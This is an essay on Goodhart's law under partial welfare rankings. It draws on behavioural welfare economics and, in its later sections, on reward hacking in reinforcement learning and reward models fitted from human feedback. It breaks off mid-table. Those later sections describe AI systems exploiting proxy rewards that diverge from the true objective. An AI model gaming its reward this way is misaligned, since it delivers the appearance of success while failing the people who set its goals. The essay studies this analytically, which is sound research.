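# Goodhart's law when the welfare criterion ranks only some options

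## Proxies and welfare criteria that leave options unranked

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a less reliable guide to the goal it stands for once people optimize it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, and most people now know it in the wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A proxy is a number that people optimize in place of what they want. For example, citation counts are a proxy for good science, and test scores for education.

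American school testing is a well-measured case. States test nearly every pupil in grades 3 to 8 each year, and schools are accountable for the results. A national exam, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), tests only a sample of pupils and has much lower stakes. If state scores rose only because pupils learned more, NAEP scores should rise about as fast. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) found that the trend in state scores from 2009 to 2024 exceeded the NAEP trend by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2009) had already found considerable "test score inflation" in several states, meaning gains on high-stakes exams that outpace gains on low-stakes ones. Teaching to the test, cheating, or a difference in what the two exams cover would each produce such a gap. The gap is modest, and the two trends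 correlate at between 0.74 and 0.83, so state scores still carry a good deal of information about what NAEP measures.

NAEP is only another test, so concluding that education suffered requires some account of what counts as more or less education. The formal work on Goodhart's law provides that account in one particular way.

### Goals that give every outcome a number

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. In the regressional one, selecting for a high proxy also selects for error in the proxy, so the pupils with the best scores owe them partly to luck. In the extremal one, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. In the causal one, the person in charge intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher alters grades without improving what pupils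 learn. In the adversarial one, someone with other goals exploits the proxy, as in the possibly apocryphal story of people who bred cobras to collect a colonial bounty on dead ones.

Their models start from a set of possible states of the world. Each state *s* has a number G(*s*), which measures how well it serves the goal, and a number M(*s*), the proxy. Someone who cannot observe G keeps only the states where M reaches some cutoff. In the regressional model, M = G + noise. A state with a very high M probably has both a high G and a lot of noise, so G predictably falls short of M. In one version of the extremal model, G = M + x when M is at most some value *a*, and G = M + y when M is above it. A wind gauge that reads too low beyond its design limit behaves this way. Both formulas involve arithmetic on G, so G must be numerical. The causal models contain no such sum, but they depend on the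 correlation between G and M, which also requires numerical values.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. They study the correlation between M and G among the options that score highest on M, such as the top 1%, as that group shrinks. If the correlation goes to zero, they call the Goodhart effect weak, because pushing the proxy further is useless for the goal. If it turns negative, they call the effect strong, because pushing further does harm. They add an infinite version, in which the average of G inside the group falls without limit.

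Which of these happens depends on how often very large discrepancies occur. When the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation falls toward zero, but extremely slowly. The result is worse when G is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy follows a power law, so that huge errors are rare but not negligible. As selection gets stricter, the average G then rises, falls sharply, and finally returns to its value without selection. For such heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.9 with the goal can become counterproductive once selection is stricter than the top 49%.

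A follow-up, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), drops the assumption that discrepancy and goal are independent and changes the definitions. The new definitions are based mainly on the average of G among options whose M exceeds a rising cutoff. The effect is strong if that average sinks to the lowest value G can take, and weak if it stays below some level short of the maximum. It is benign if the average climbs to the maximum even though the correlation goes to zero. If the average climbs to the maximum and the correlation stays positive, there is no Goodhart effect. The case with two normal distributions, which was weak under the 2024 definitions, is now benign. The power-law case above changes from strong to weak, because its average G ends up in the middle of the range rather than at the bottom. A report of a "weak" effect is therefore ambiguous unless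 it states which definition it uses.

Both definitions, though, require a value of G for every outcome. Recent work on AI makes the same assumption. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) posits a true objective that assigns a number to each prompt-output pair, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) states its version of Goodhart's law in terms of a true reward function. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) describe the strong regime as one where the developer's utility becomes negatively correlated with the proxy.

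Definitions of Goodhart's law that assume a definite goal, G, still serve as a warning. If proxies fail even when the goal is definite, people whose goals are less definite have no reason to feel safer. The definitions are harder to use as a test of whether a given proxy has failed a given group of people, because the test requires a value of G, and the evidence about what those people want may not determine one.

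### A criterion with gaps

Economists usually infer what is good for people from what they choose, but choices can conflict. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked 200 employees in Amsterdam to choose a free snack that would arrive in a week. The employees could pick fruit or an unhealthy snack (chocolate bars, crisps or nuts). A week later they could choose again, and they took far more unhealthy snacks than they had picked in advance.

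The timing of the choice is a frame, a feature of the situation that affects what people choose but not what is available. Wording and default options are also frames. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) describe two ways to resolve a conflict between an advance choice and a later one. One could argue that temptation distorts the later choice and trust the advance one, or argue that people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment and trust the later one. They hold that choices alone cannot settle this, and they propose keeping both as evidence and accepting the ambiguity.

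A welfare criterion is a relation that ranks options as better or worse for a person or a group. On Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, the unambiguous choice relation (P*), x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If an employee choosing between an apple and chocolate picks the apple in advance but the chocolate on the spot, the criterion leaves the two unranked.

Read and van Leeuwen give a numerical example in which a healthy snack yields 25 units of benefit at once and 200 later, while an unhealthy one yields 100 at once and 100 later. If a person gives half weight to all later benefits, then when they choose a snack to eat immediately, the healthy one is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the unhealthy one 100 + 50 = 150. When they choose one period ahead, all the benefits are in the future, so the values are 112.5 and 100. The table adds two more invented snacks.

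| Snack | Benefit at once, later | Value when choosing ahead | Value when choosing on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 25, 200 | 112.5 | 125 |
| Chocolate bar | 100, 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Crisps | 100, 60 | 80 | 130 |
| Stale biscuit | 40, 40 | 40 | 60 |

Only the order within each column matters here, because it determines what the person picks. The criterion ranks one snack above another if the first is higher in both columns. The chocolate therefore ranks above the crisps, and the other three snacks all rank above the biscuit. But the apple is above the chocolate and the crisps in one column and below them in the other, so the criterion doesn't rank it against either. A criterion like this, which ranks four of the six pairs and leaves two unranked, is called a partial ranking.

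The crisps and the biscuit are dominated, meaning that another available option beats each of them. The apple and the chocolate are undominated. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls undominated options "maximal" and uses "optimal" only for an option at least as good as every other. The apple and the chocolate are therefore maximal, but no snack in the table is optimal.

An unranked pair is different from a tie, as the table shows. If the apple and the chocolate were equally good, anything worse than the chocolate would also be worse than the apple. The crisps are worse than the chocolate, but the criterion does not rank them below the apple.

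A completion is a ranking of all the options that agrees with every ranking the criterion makes. Leaving ties aside, there are three here, since the apple can go above the chocolate, between the chocolate and the crisps, or just below the crisps. The first and last match the columns of the table, and the middle one matches neither. Any of them would restore the G that the formulas need, at least as an order, but the answer then depends on which one somebody picks. Suppose an employer scores snacks by how fast a tray of them empties, and the chocolate goes fastest, then the crisps, then the apples, then the biscuits. For the three snacks with the highest proxy scores, the correlation between their order on the proxy and their order in the completion is +1 with the apple below the crisps, +0.5 with the apple in the middle, and −0.5 with the apple on top. By the 2024 definitions, −0.5 would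 look like a strong Goodhart effect and +1 like none, even though the proxy and the snacks are the same.

A gap in a ranking has a single right completion only if it can close in exactly one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes such gaps, which often exist because the person lacks knowledge or has not thought enough, from gaps that could close in several ways and gaps that nobody can close.

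### Selecting a dominated option, or an unranked one

Judging a proxy also involves comparing the result with a baseline, the outcome that would have occurred without the optimization. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that one of their causal effects need not leave things worse than they would have been without optimizing, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang compare their power-law case with the average under no selection. When the welfare criterion assigns every outcome a number, the result must be better than the baseline, worse than it or equally good. A criterion that ranks only some outcomes may also leave the two unranked.

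Suppose the employer used to hand out apples every afternoon, which makes apples the baseline, and now picks the snack by some proxy. Anyone judging the proxy has to distinguish between two possible outcomes.

The proxy may select an option that the criterion ranks below an available one. If the employer chooses by snacks per euro and picks crisps, the workers get crisps when they could have had chocolate, which is better in both frames. The proxy must have scored the crisps at least as high as the chocolate, which is a reversal. Every completion of the criterion ranks the chocolate above the crisps, so the choice is wrong under all of them.

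Or the proxy may select an option that the criterion cannot rank against the baseline or the alternatives. If the employer goes by how fast the tray empties, chocolate wins. Nothing on offer beats it, so the employer has not selected a dominated option. But the criterion does not place chocolate above the apples that the workers used to get, or below them. One completion makes the switch a loss and the other two make it a gain. (Counting completions settles nothing, since they are not votes.)

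The two can also occur together. The crisps are worse than the chocolate and unranked against the apples. Someone who compared the crisps only with the baseline would find no ranking and could easily miss that a better snack was available.

The usual definitions of Goodhart's law do not settle whether a move from apples to chocolate is a failure, and three verdicts are possible. The move may be harmless, because no available option ranks above what the workers end up with. Whether the proxy failed may be undefined until someone completes the ranking. Or the move may be a separate kind of failure, in which optimization has taken people from an outcome they had to one that their own choices do not show to be at least as good.

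## Building the welfare ranking from inconsistent choices

Someone judging a proxy has to know which pairs the criterion ranks to choose among those verdicts. For the snacks, the ranking came from comparing two columns of numbers that a formula supplied. Real evidence is a record of what people picked on different occasions and from different selections. Bernheim and Rangel (2009) explain how to derive a ranking from such a record.

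### Recording the choices

The first step is to list the options. An option can be a snack, a lottery, or a plan for a lifetime's spending, as long as its description covers everything about the outcome that matters to the person.

The second step is to separate the features of the options from the frames. If "an apple picked a week ahead" and "an apple picked on the spot" counted as two different options, no choices would conflict, but each option would be available on only one kind of occasion, so choices would offer little guidance about anything else. Bernheim and Rangel's test is to imagine that someone else makes the decision on the person's behalf. A car's color is the same whoever picks the car, so color is a feature. The moment at which the person picks loses its meaning when someone else picks, so it is a frame. By the same test, Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*,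 counts hunger at the time of choosing as a frame and hunger at the time of eating as part of the outcome. Analysts can disagree about where to draw this line, but the method works wherever they draw it and makes the source of their disagreement easier to find.

The third step is to define the welfare-relevant domain, the set of choice situations that count as evidence. A choice situation consists of a menu (the set of available options) and a frame. Bernheim and Rangel want an explicit justification for leaving any choice situation out. They assume that every finite menu appears in the domain under at least one frame, and that the person always picks something. The first assumption covers many menus, since four snacks make 11 menus with at least two items, and ten snacks make 1,013. Nobody observes that many choices, so the rest have to come from a reliable model of the person's behavior.

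The fourth step is to record what the person picks in each choice situation. If they would be equally willing to take either of two options, both go in the record.

The last step is to compare the options pair by pair, which gives three relations.

| Relation | When it holds | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|
| x P* y | The person never chooses y when x is available | x is better than y |
| x R′ y | When both are available, the person chooses y only if they would also choose x | x is no worse than y |
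| x R* y | The person chooses x at least once when y is available | x might be better than y |

P* is the criterion that ranked the snacks. R′ is weaker because it allows for ties. R* is weaker still, since x R* y means only that y does not rank above x under P*. For any two options, R* holds in at least one direction. When it holds in both, as it does for the apple and the chocolate, P* leaves the pair unranked.

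### Why the ranking has no cycles

P* never runs in a circle. If it did, a planner could keep "improving" an outcome until it was back where it started. Suppose that a P* b, b P* c and c P* a, and that the person can choose any of the three. They cannot choose b because a is available, c because b is available, or a because c is available. They would have to choose nothing, which contradicts the second assumption. The same argument works for a circle of any length. Bernheim and Rangel prove that a circle is also impossible when some of the links are only R′, provided that at least one is P*.

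The argument depends on knowing what the person chooses when all the options are available at once. Bernheim and Rangel show this with three options and no frames.

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| a, b | a |
| b, c | b |
| a, c | c |
| a, b, c | a |

The person never chooses b when a is available, or c when b is available, so a ranks above b and b ranks above c. They choose c when only a and c are available, but a when all three are, so a and c are unranked relative to each other. On the full menu, a is the only undominated option.

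If the last row is missing, the record contains no choice of a when c is available, so c beats a. Since a beats b and b beats c, the ranking is now a cycle, and none of the three is best. A survey that asks only for pairwise comparisons produces this kind of record, so its results can contain a cycle even though P*, properly constructed, cannot.

The full example also shows that P* need not be transitive. Since a beats b and b beats c, it is tempting to conclude that a beats c. Any completion has to say so, because it puts all the options in a single order. But the person chose c when the menu was just a and c, and ranking a above c would overrule that choice. So even when every completion agrees about a pair, P* may leave it unranked. (This cannot happen with the snacks, where each frame produces a consistent order of its own.)

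If the person picks x from a menu in the domain, P* cannot rank another option on that menu above x, because that would require that they never pick x when the other option is available. Many other relations have this property, including the one that ranks nothing, but Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* is the most discerning of them. Suppose another relation ranks x above y and P* does not. Then the person chose y at least once when x was available, and the other relation implies that they could have improved on that choice. Any relation without such implications can therefore rank only pairs that P* already ranks. P* may still rank very little if frames reverse most of the person's choices.

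An option can be undominated on a menu even if the person wouldn't pick it from that menu. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavor, but leaves with nothing when there are thirty flavors. On the menu of thirty, taking nothing is undominated because the shopper chooses it. Strawberry is also undominated, because the shopper chooses it over each of the alternatives on simpler menus, so choices alone don't determine which of the two is better.

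### Missing data

The definition of P* can mislead when the record of choices is incomplete. Suppose an office offers apples on some days and pears on others, but never both. Nobody ever chooses a pear when an apple is available, or an apple when a pear is available, so a literal reading of the definition ranks each fruit above the other.

Offering the apple and the pear together may not fix this. If they appear only alongside chocolate, and everyone takes the chocolate, both statements are still true. The problem doesn't arise in Bernheim and Rangel's theory, because they assume that the domain includes the menu with just an apple and a pear. With real data, a safer rule is to rank x above y only if the record contains at least one choice of x when y was available and no choice of y when x was available. If it contains neither kind of choice, the pair belongs on a separate list of missing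 data, because an unranked pair is one on which the evidence conflicts.

Sparse data can also make the welfare ranking look more complete than it is. A person who chose x over y in one situation may choose y over x in another, so more evidence about a pair can remove a ranking but never strengthen it. With only one choice for each pair, every pair looks settled, but some of those rankings might well disappear if the data included the same people's choices under a second frame.

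### A consumer with an anchor

Someone who has just seen a high arbitrary number, known as an anchor, may spend more on a good than someone who has seen a low one. Each may still choose consistently as long as the anchor stays the same. Bernheim and Rangel analyze this pattern in general terms, but a numerical example makes it easier to follow.

Suppose a consumer has a budget of 100 for two goods that each cost 1 per unit, and buys amounts y and z. She chooses as if she were maximizing ln(y) + d ln(z), where the anchor sets d between 1/4 and 1. If she spends the whole budget, y = 100 − z, and her chosen z satisfies 1/(100 − z) = d/z. That gives z = 100d/(1 + d), so she spends 20 on z when d = 1/4 and 50 when d = 1.

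| Spending on y, z | Value when d = 1/4 | Value when d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 10 | 5.08 | 6.80 |
| 80, 20 | 5.13 | 7.38 |
| 60, 40 | 5.02 | 7.78 |
| 50, 50 | 4.89 | 7.82 |
| 40, 60 | 4.71 | 7.78 |

As with the snacks, only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The difference between any two rows changes linearly with d, so a row that is ahead of another in both columns is also ahead at every anchor in between, and P* ranks it higher.

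The 80/20 split beats 90/10 in both columns, and it beats every other split that puts less than 20 on z. Likewise, 50/50 beats every split that puts more than 50 on z. At some anchor, she would choose each split in between over all the others, so no other split can rank above it. For example, she would spend 33.3 on z when d = 1/2. If she spends the whole budget, the undominated splits are therefore exactly those with between 20 and 50 on z, and P* ranks none of them against each other.

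A dominated split can still be unranked against some undominated ones. The 40/60 split is worse than 50/50, but it is unranked against 80/20 because 80/20 is ahead in one column and behind in the other. Comparing 40/60 with 60/40 shows how R′ and P* differ. The 60/40 split is ahead at every anchor except the highest, where she would take either. So 60/40 is no worse than 40/60 according to R′, but P* does not rank it higher.

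If the anchor could move d only between 0.9 and 1, the undominated range would shrink to between 47.4 and 50. An anchor that pushed d above 1 would stretch the range past 50. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, in general, P* approaches the ordinary ranking that economists would infer from consistent choices as inconsistencies become small. They also use P* to derive upper and lower bounds on what a change is worth in money.

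### Removing mistaken choices

Bernheim and Rangel use the term "pruning" for removing choice situations from the domain. Pruning has the opposite effect from adding data. When fewer situations remain, there are fewer in which the person might choose y over x, so P* keeps its rankings and may gain new ones. If choices made under anchors that push d above 1/2 were pruned, the consumer's undominated range would run from 20 to 33.3, and 50/50 would become dominated. If the on-the-spot snack choices were pruned, P* would rank all four snacks in the order of the advance choices.

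Justifying the removal of a choice is harder than working out the effect of removing it. Three ways to decide which choices count all have problems. We could ask people which of their own choices should count, but someone who decides in advance whether to trust their advance choices is making another advance choice, and there is no special reason to let that one settle the matter. We could follow the choice that people make most often, but the answer then depends on how we count occasions, and the best conditions for choosing may be rare. We could keep only simple choices between two options, but this can bring back the cycle from the three-option example.

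Bernheim and Rangel think the best reason to remove a choice is evidence that the person misunderstood what was available. They mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know traffic comes from the right. Nobody would infer that these visitors want an accident. Neuroscience can provide evidence of a misunderstanding, but a simple test of what the person knows may be enough.

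Bernheim makes this more exact in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016). A choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, given the information available to them, and would choose differently in a setting without that misunderstanding. In one of his examples, a seller can describe the same asset as $10 invested for 15 days at 6% a day, compounded daily, or as a payment of $24 in 15 days. Suppose someone would pay up to $15 under the first description and up to $20 under the second. That shows only that wording matters. If the person also fails a test on compound interest, there is a reason to drop the choices made under the first description and keep the others. P* then ranks the asset above $18 in cash, which it could not do when both sets of choices counted.

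By that standard, Bernheim faults a study of sales taxes by Chetty, Looney and Kroft. Shoppers bought less when price tags included the tax, and the researchers treated purchases under the ordinary tags as mistaken. But their survey found that shoppers knew about the tax. Shoppers may have forgotten it while shopping, but the new tags may instead have drawn their attention to a different consideration, in which case neither choice was a mistake. When the evidence is this uncertain, an analyst can construct P* both with and without the disputed choices and report any rankings that depend on them.

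### The case for modeling how people choose

Some economists think that P* can be wrong, not just incomplete, because people often fail to notice options. Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, models shoppers who ignore any good priced above a personal limit and choose the best of what remains. A shopper might value a jacket at $80 but never look at anything over $50. She would gain from buying the jacket at $60 but never does, so P* ranks keeping the $60 above having the jacket. In Patel's model all shoppers have the same preferences, so an analyst can learn what the jacket is worth to her by watching others. If some shoppers pay attention at every price, they stop buying the jacket when its price reaches $80.

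Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, in *Revealed Attention* (2012), also show that welfare judgments can mislead if they ignore how people choose. Their model uses only one person's choices and assumes that removing an option the person had not noticed does not change what they notice. So if removing an option they didn't choose changes their choice, they must have noticed that option and preferred their original choice to it.

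This can contradict P*. Suppose a diner orders the risotto when offered risotto, pasta and salad, but orders the salad when the pasta is removed. She must have noticed the pasta and preferred the risotto to it. Offered pasta, a burger and salad, she orders the pasta, but without the burger she orders the salad. So she prefers the pasta to the burger, and therefore the risotto to the burger. If she never notices the risotto when a burger is on the menu, she never orders it then, and P* ranks the burger above the risotto even though she prefers the risotto.

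Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, make a general case for basing welfare analysis on models of how people choose. Bernheim had already answered one version of the objection in 2008. He argues that good evidence for a model would usually also justify pruning. If the diner doesn't notice the risotto when the burger is on the menu, the diner misunderstands what is available on every menu that has both, and those choices should not count.

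That reply works only in part, because pruning removes the wrong ranking but may not supply the right one. In the diner's case, no menu with both dishes is left in the domain, so the analyst has no data on that pair. To rank the risotto above the burger, the analyst would need another observation, such as a dinner at which the waiter points out both dishes. Bernheim says only that he suspects pruning would generally lead to the same conclusions as the correct model.

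Bernheim also replies that choices rarely show which model is correct. In the snack example, the person might give later benefits half weight because they irrationally overvalue the present, which would make the apple the better snack, or because they are irrationally anxious about the future, which would make the chocolate better. Both explanations predict the same choices. He doubts that brain scans could settle the question, because the disagreement is over which of the person's motives to call a preference.

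Patel's results support both sides. A common alternative to the limited-attention model assumes that shoppers notice everything but have different tastes. Patel proves that the limited-attention model can explain any choices that the usual version of this alternative can. But the limited-attention model implies larger losses when a price rises. Two analysts with the same data could therefore report different losses, and the data may not be enough to choose between the models. It seems reasonable to judge a proxy by starting with P* and then checking the rankings in which people may never have noticed the losing option.

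The economist Robert Sugden rejects the search for hidden preferences behind inconsistent choices. In 2004 he proposed an approach based on people's opportunities, which does not assume coherent preferences. His objection applies more directly to the models than to P*, which does not depend on any claim about what lies behind a choice. But using P* to rank outcomes on people's behalf still needs some justification. In 2008 Bernheim offered several, including the idea that choices deserve respect simply because they are choices.

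By 2016 Bernheim had revised some of his earlier views, but he kept P* and showed that it is the only relation that has no cycles, includes every unambiguous choice and never overrules a choice left in the domain. He now justified it by arguing that people are the best judges of their own well-being when they understand their options. He also doubted that people already have a complete set of "true preferences". He thought they weigh the different parts of their experience only when they must decide something or answer a question, and may weigh them differently in different frames. If he is right, some pairs of options would stay unranked even for a person who understood both perfectly.

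## Testing whether the proxy reverses a welfare ranking

Once an analyst knows which pairs the criterion ranks, they can check a proxy in two ways. In the reversal test, they look for any ranked pair in which the proxy scores the worse option at least as high as the better one. In the dominance test, they check only whether the criterion ranks another available option above the one the proxy selects.

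A proxy can fail the reversal test and still pass the dominance test. Suppose the employer buys whichever snack has the most sugar. The chocolate bar has 25 grams, the apple 15, the stale biscuit 8 and the crisps 1. The criterion ranks the crisps above the biscuit, but the biscuit has more sugar, so the proxy reverses that ranking. The employer still buys the chocolate, and the criterion ranks no snack above it.

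The reversal would matter if the menu changed. For example, if the shop ran out of chocolate and apples, the employer would buy stale biscuits instead of crisps. It would also matter if the employer improved the score step by step, because replacing crisps with biscuits raises the score. Ties count as reversals for a similar reason, because if two options share the top score, the employer could end up with either.

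A proxy that passes the reversal test always passes the dominance test. Let m be the option with the highest score on some menu. If the criterion ranked another available option x above m, then x would score higher than m, which is impossible.

This proof doesn't assume that the ranking is transitive, so it works for P*. Conversely, if the proxy selects an undominated option from every menu, however ties are broken, then it reverses no pair. A reversed pair would itself be a menu of two, from which the proxy could select the worse option.

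For any finite set of options, some proxy passes the reversal test. Because P* has no cycles, at least one option is undominated. We can rank that option first, remove it, and repeat with the rest until we have a completion. Ties aside, a proxy passes exactly when its order is a completion. Of the 24 possible orders of the four snacks, three pass, and they differ on whether apples are better than chocolate.

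*Empirical Welfare Economics* (Chambers and Echenique, 2022) helps to show what the dominance test can establish. The paper derives an incomplete ranking from a finite record of what each member of a group bought at various prices, assuming that people prefer more to less and that a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse one. An allocation of goods is efficient if no reallocation would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. The paper proves that an allocation is efficient for some utilities consistent with the record if and only if no other allocation dominates it under the incomplete ranking. An allocation that fails this test is therefore inefficient for all utilities that fit the data, while one that passes is efficient for at least one set of them, but not necessarily for every set. Two allocations may both pass even though no single set of utilities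 makes both of them efficient.

### Two proxies for the anchored consumer

For the consumer with a budget of 100 and a movable anchor, a split is undominated when she spends between 20 and 50 on z. Suppose a retailer fills a subscription box for her and scores each box by how much of her budget goes to z. This proxy fails both tests. It scores spending 60 on z above spending 50, although 50 is better at every anchor, and it selects the box that spends all 100 on z, which is dominated.

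The boxes are dominated as soon as z passes 50, but someone who compared each box only with her previous spending would notice the problem late. If she used to spend 20 on z, the new box ranks below her old split only when z passes 80, because 80/20 and 20/80 have the same value at the highest anchor.

Now suppose the retailer scores boxes by what the customer would choose under the high anchor (d = 1), so 50/50 wins. P* ranks one split above another only if it is ahead at every anchor, including this one, so the proxy never reverses a P* ranking and its choice is undominated. But P* does not rank 50/50 against 80/20. The retailer has moved 30 units of the customer's spending, and her choices don't show whether the change is better or worse for her.

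This result depends on which choices are in the welfare-relevant domain. If an analyst had reason to exclude the choices made under anchors that push d above 1/2, 50/50 would become dominated, and the same proxy would fail both tests.

### Linear utilities and weighted sums

The consumer's values at intermediate anchors are weighted averages of her values at the two extremes, so they never reverse a ranking on which both extremes agree. When the utilities and the proxy are linear, the converse also holds, so an analyst can test a proxy without listing pairs of options.

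Suppose a list of numbers describes each option, and a linear utility multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results. There are finitely many such utilities, u₁ to uₙ, which may belong to different people or to one person in different frames. The criterion is unanimity: x is at least as good as y if every utility of x is at least as high as that of y. Suppose also that options can vary in every direction. Then a linear proxy M never scores x below y in such a case if and only if

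M = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where none of the weights a₁ to aₙ is negative and b is any constant.

If M is a weighted sum of the utilities with no negative weights, it cannot fall unless some utility falls. If M can't be written as such a sum, Farkas's lemma, a result about systems of linear inequalities, implies that some change in the options lowers M without lowering any of the utilities. Making that change to an option y gives an option x that is at least as good for everyone but scores lower on M.

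Suppose a library opens for e evening hours and w weekend hours. One group of readers has utility u₁ = 2e + w, and the other has u₂ = e + 2w. The council scores timetables by the number of visits. Each evening hour brings three visits and each weekend hour brings one, so the score is M = 3e + w. Writing M as a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ requires 2a₁ + a₂ = 3 and a₁ + 2a₂ = 1, and the only solution is a₁ = 5/3 and a₂ = −1/3.

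The negative weight means that some timetable change would be better for both groups but reduce visits. One such change is to drop two evening hours and add five weekend hours. This raises u₁ by 1 and u₂ by 8, but it costs the library one visit. (If the library had only a few timetables to choose from, such a swap might not be available, and a negative weight would be a warning and not proof of a reversal.)

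The visit count rewards both kinds of hours, and both groups value both kinds, so a proxy can fail even if it rewards only things that everyone wants. A proxy passes if it counts an evening hour for between half as much and twice as much as a weekend hour, which is the range spanned by the two groups. Counting total hours passes, with a weight of 1/3 on each utility.

If a₂ were zero, a change that helped only the second group would leave M the same. That tie is a reversal if the criterion counts the change as an improvement. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) shows that, for such a criterion, it must be possible to choose weights that are all positive. If the criterion ranks x above y only when everyone is strictly better off, one positive weight is enough, as long as none is negative.

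The economist John Harsanyi proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 1955. His options are lotteries, and expected utility is linear in probabilities, so the outcomes themselves need no numerical features. If a group's ranking of lotteries follows the rules of expected utility and respects unanimity, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Peitler and Schlag point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2024) that the theorem does not identify the weights, and different weights settle the unranked pairs differently.

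Real proxies will rarely satisfy the condition exactly. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that Harsanyi's conclusion still holds approximately when the violations are small. If the proxy's score for x is at most ε below its score for y whenever everyone finds x at least as good as y, then some weighted sum of individual utilities, with no negative weights, differs from the proxy by at most ε/2 at every option. To use this result, an analyst needs an upper bound on the reversal across all possible pairs, which a sample of pairs does not provide.

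### Earlier work with a complete goal

If there is only one utility, u₁, a proxy that meets the condition is a non-negative weighted sum of u₁ alone, so it is either a constant, which ties every option, or u₁ on a different scale. A useful proxy must therefore rank every pair exactly as the goal does.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved a result of this kind for reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns to act in ways that earn a high reward. They compared two reward functions, a proxy and a true one, both of which score every policy (a rule for how the system acts). They called the pair hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders. When the system may randomize freely among its actions, a pair is unhackable only if the two functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives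 every policy the same score. This again follows from linearity, because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 according to the true reward. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the true reward is 1 for the former and 2 for the latter. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, it doesn't reverse the order of any two sets of rooms. But if the robot can randomize, a reversal is possible again. Cleaning the attic half the time and otherwise doing nothing earns 0.5 on both measures, while cleaning the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

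Skalse and colleagues do not count ties as hacking, so they accept a proxy that leaves out the kitchen if the robot can't randomize. That proxy fails the reversal test because it gives no extra credit for cleaning the kitchen as well as the attic. Skalse and colleagues also prove that, for any finite set of policies that differ in how often they take some action, a proxy can be safe in their sense without being constant or equivalent to the true reward.

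They also described their definition as arguably too strict, since a system may never come across the policies on which the two rewards disagree. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues ran 30,400 simulations with pairs of reward functions, gradually increasing the pressure to optimize the proxy. In 19.3% of them, the true reward ended up below a level it had reached earlier. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if its best policy earns less of the true reward than a reference policy does.

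All of this work assumes that the true reward ranks every pair of options. A proxy with no reversals is easier to find when the criterion is partial, even if options vary freely. The library could use any exchange rate from 1/2 to 2, whereas with a single group of readers it could have used only one. The extra freedom comes entirely from pairs that the criterion doesn't rank.

### Reward models that reverse unanimous rankings

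Partial criteria also arise when developers train language models on human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers use their choices to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The developers then use the reward model as the proxy, training the language model to produce answers with high scores. One natural criterion ranks an answer above another if every annotator prefers it. Researchers call a reward model Pareto optimal if it never reverses such a ranking.

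If each annotator's utility is linear in some features of the answer, a weighted sum of their utilities would meet this requirement. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes this linearity and cites Harsanyi's theorem to support using weighted sums. The usual way of fitting a reward model may produce something other than a weighted sum.

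That method, the Bradley–Terry model, treats a choice between two answers as partly random. The further apart their rewards are, the more likely people are to choose the one with the higher reward. Developers look for the rewards that make the observed choices most likely, which means minimizing the sum, over all comparisons, of

ln(1 + e^(reward of the rejected answer − reward of the chosen answer)).

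*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a linear reward model fitted this way can reverse a unanimous ranking, even when every annotator ranks all the answers and each ranking comes from a linear utility. The proof covers a broad family of similar fitting methods, including any that minimizes a strictly convex loss.

In an invented example of how this happens, three annotators compare answers that differ in length (L) and humor (H), each measured on a 100-point scale. The first two have the utility L + 5H, so they like longer answers a little and funnier ones a lot. The third has the utility −5L − H. Each annotator judges three pairs.

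| Pair | First answer relative to second | Utility difference, annotators 1 and 2 | Utility difference, annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 points longer | +40 | −200 |
| 2 | 40 points funnier | +200 | −40 |
| 3 | 4 points shorter, 1 point funnier | +1 | +19 |

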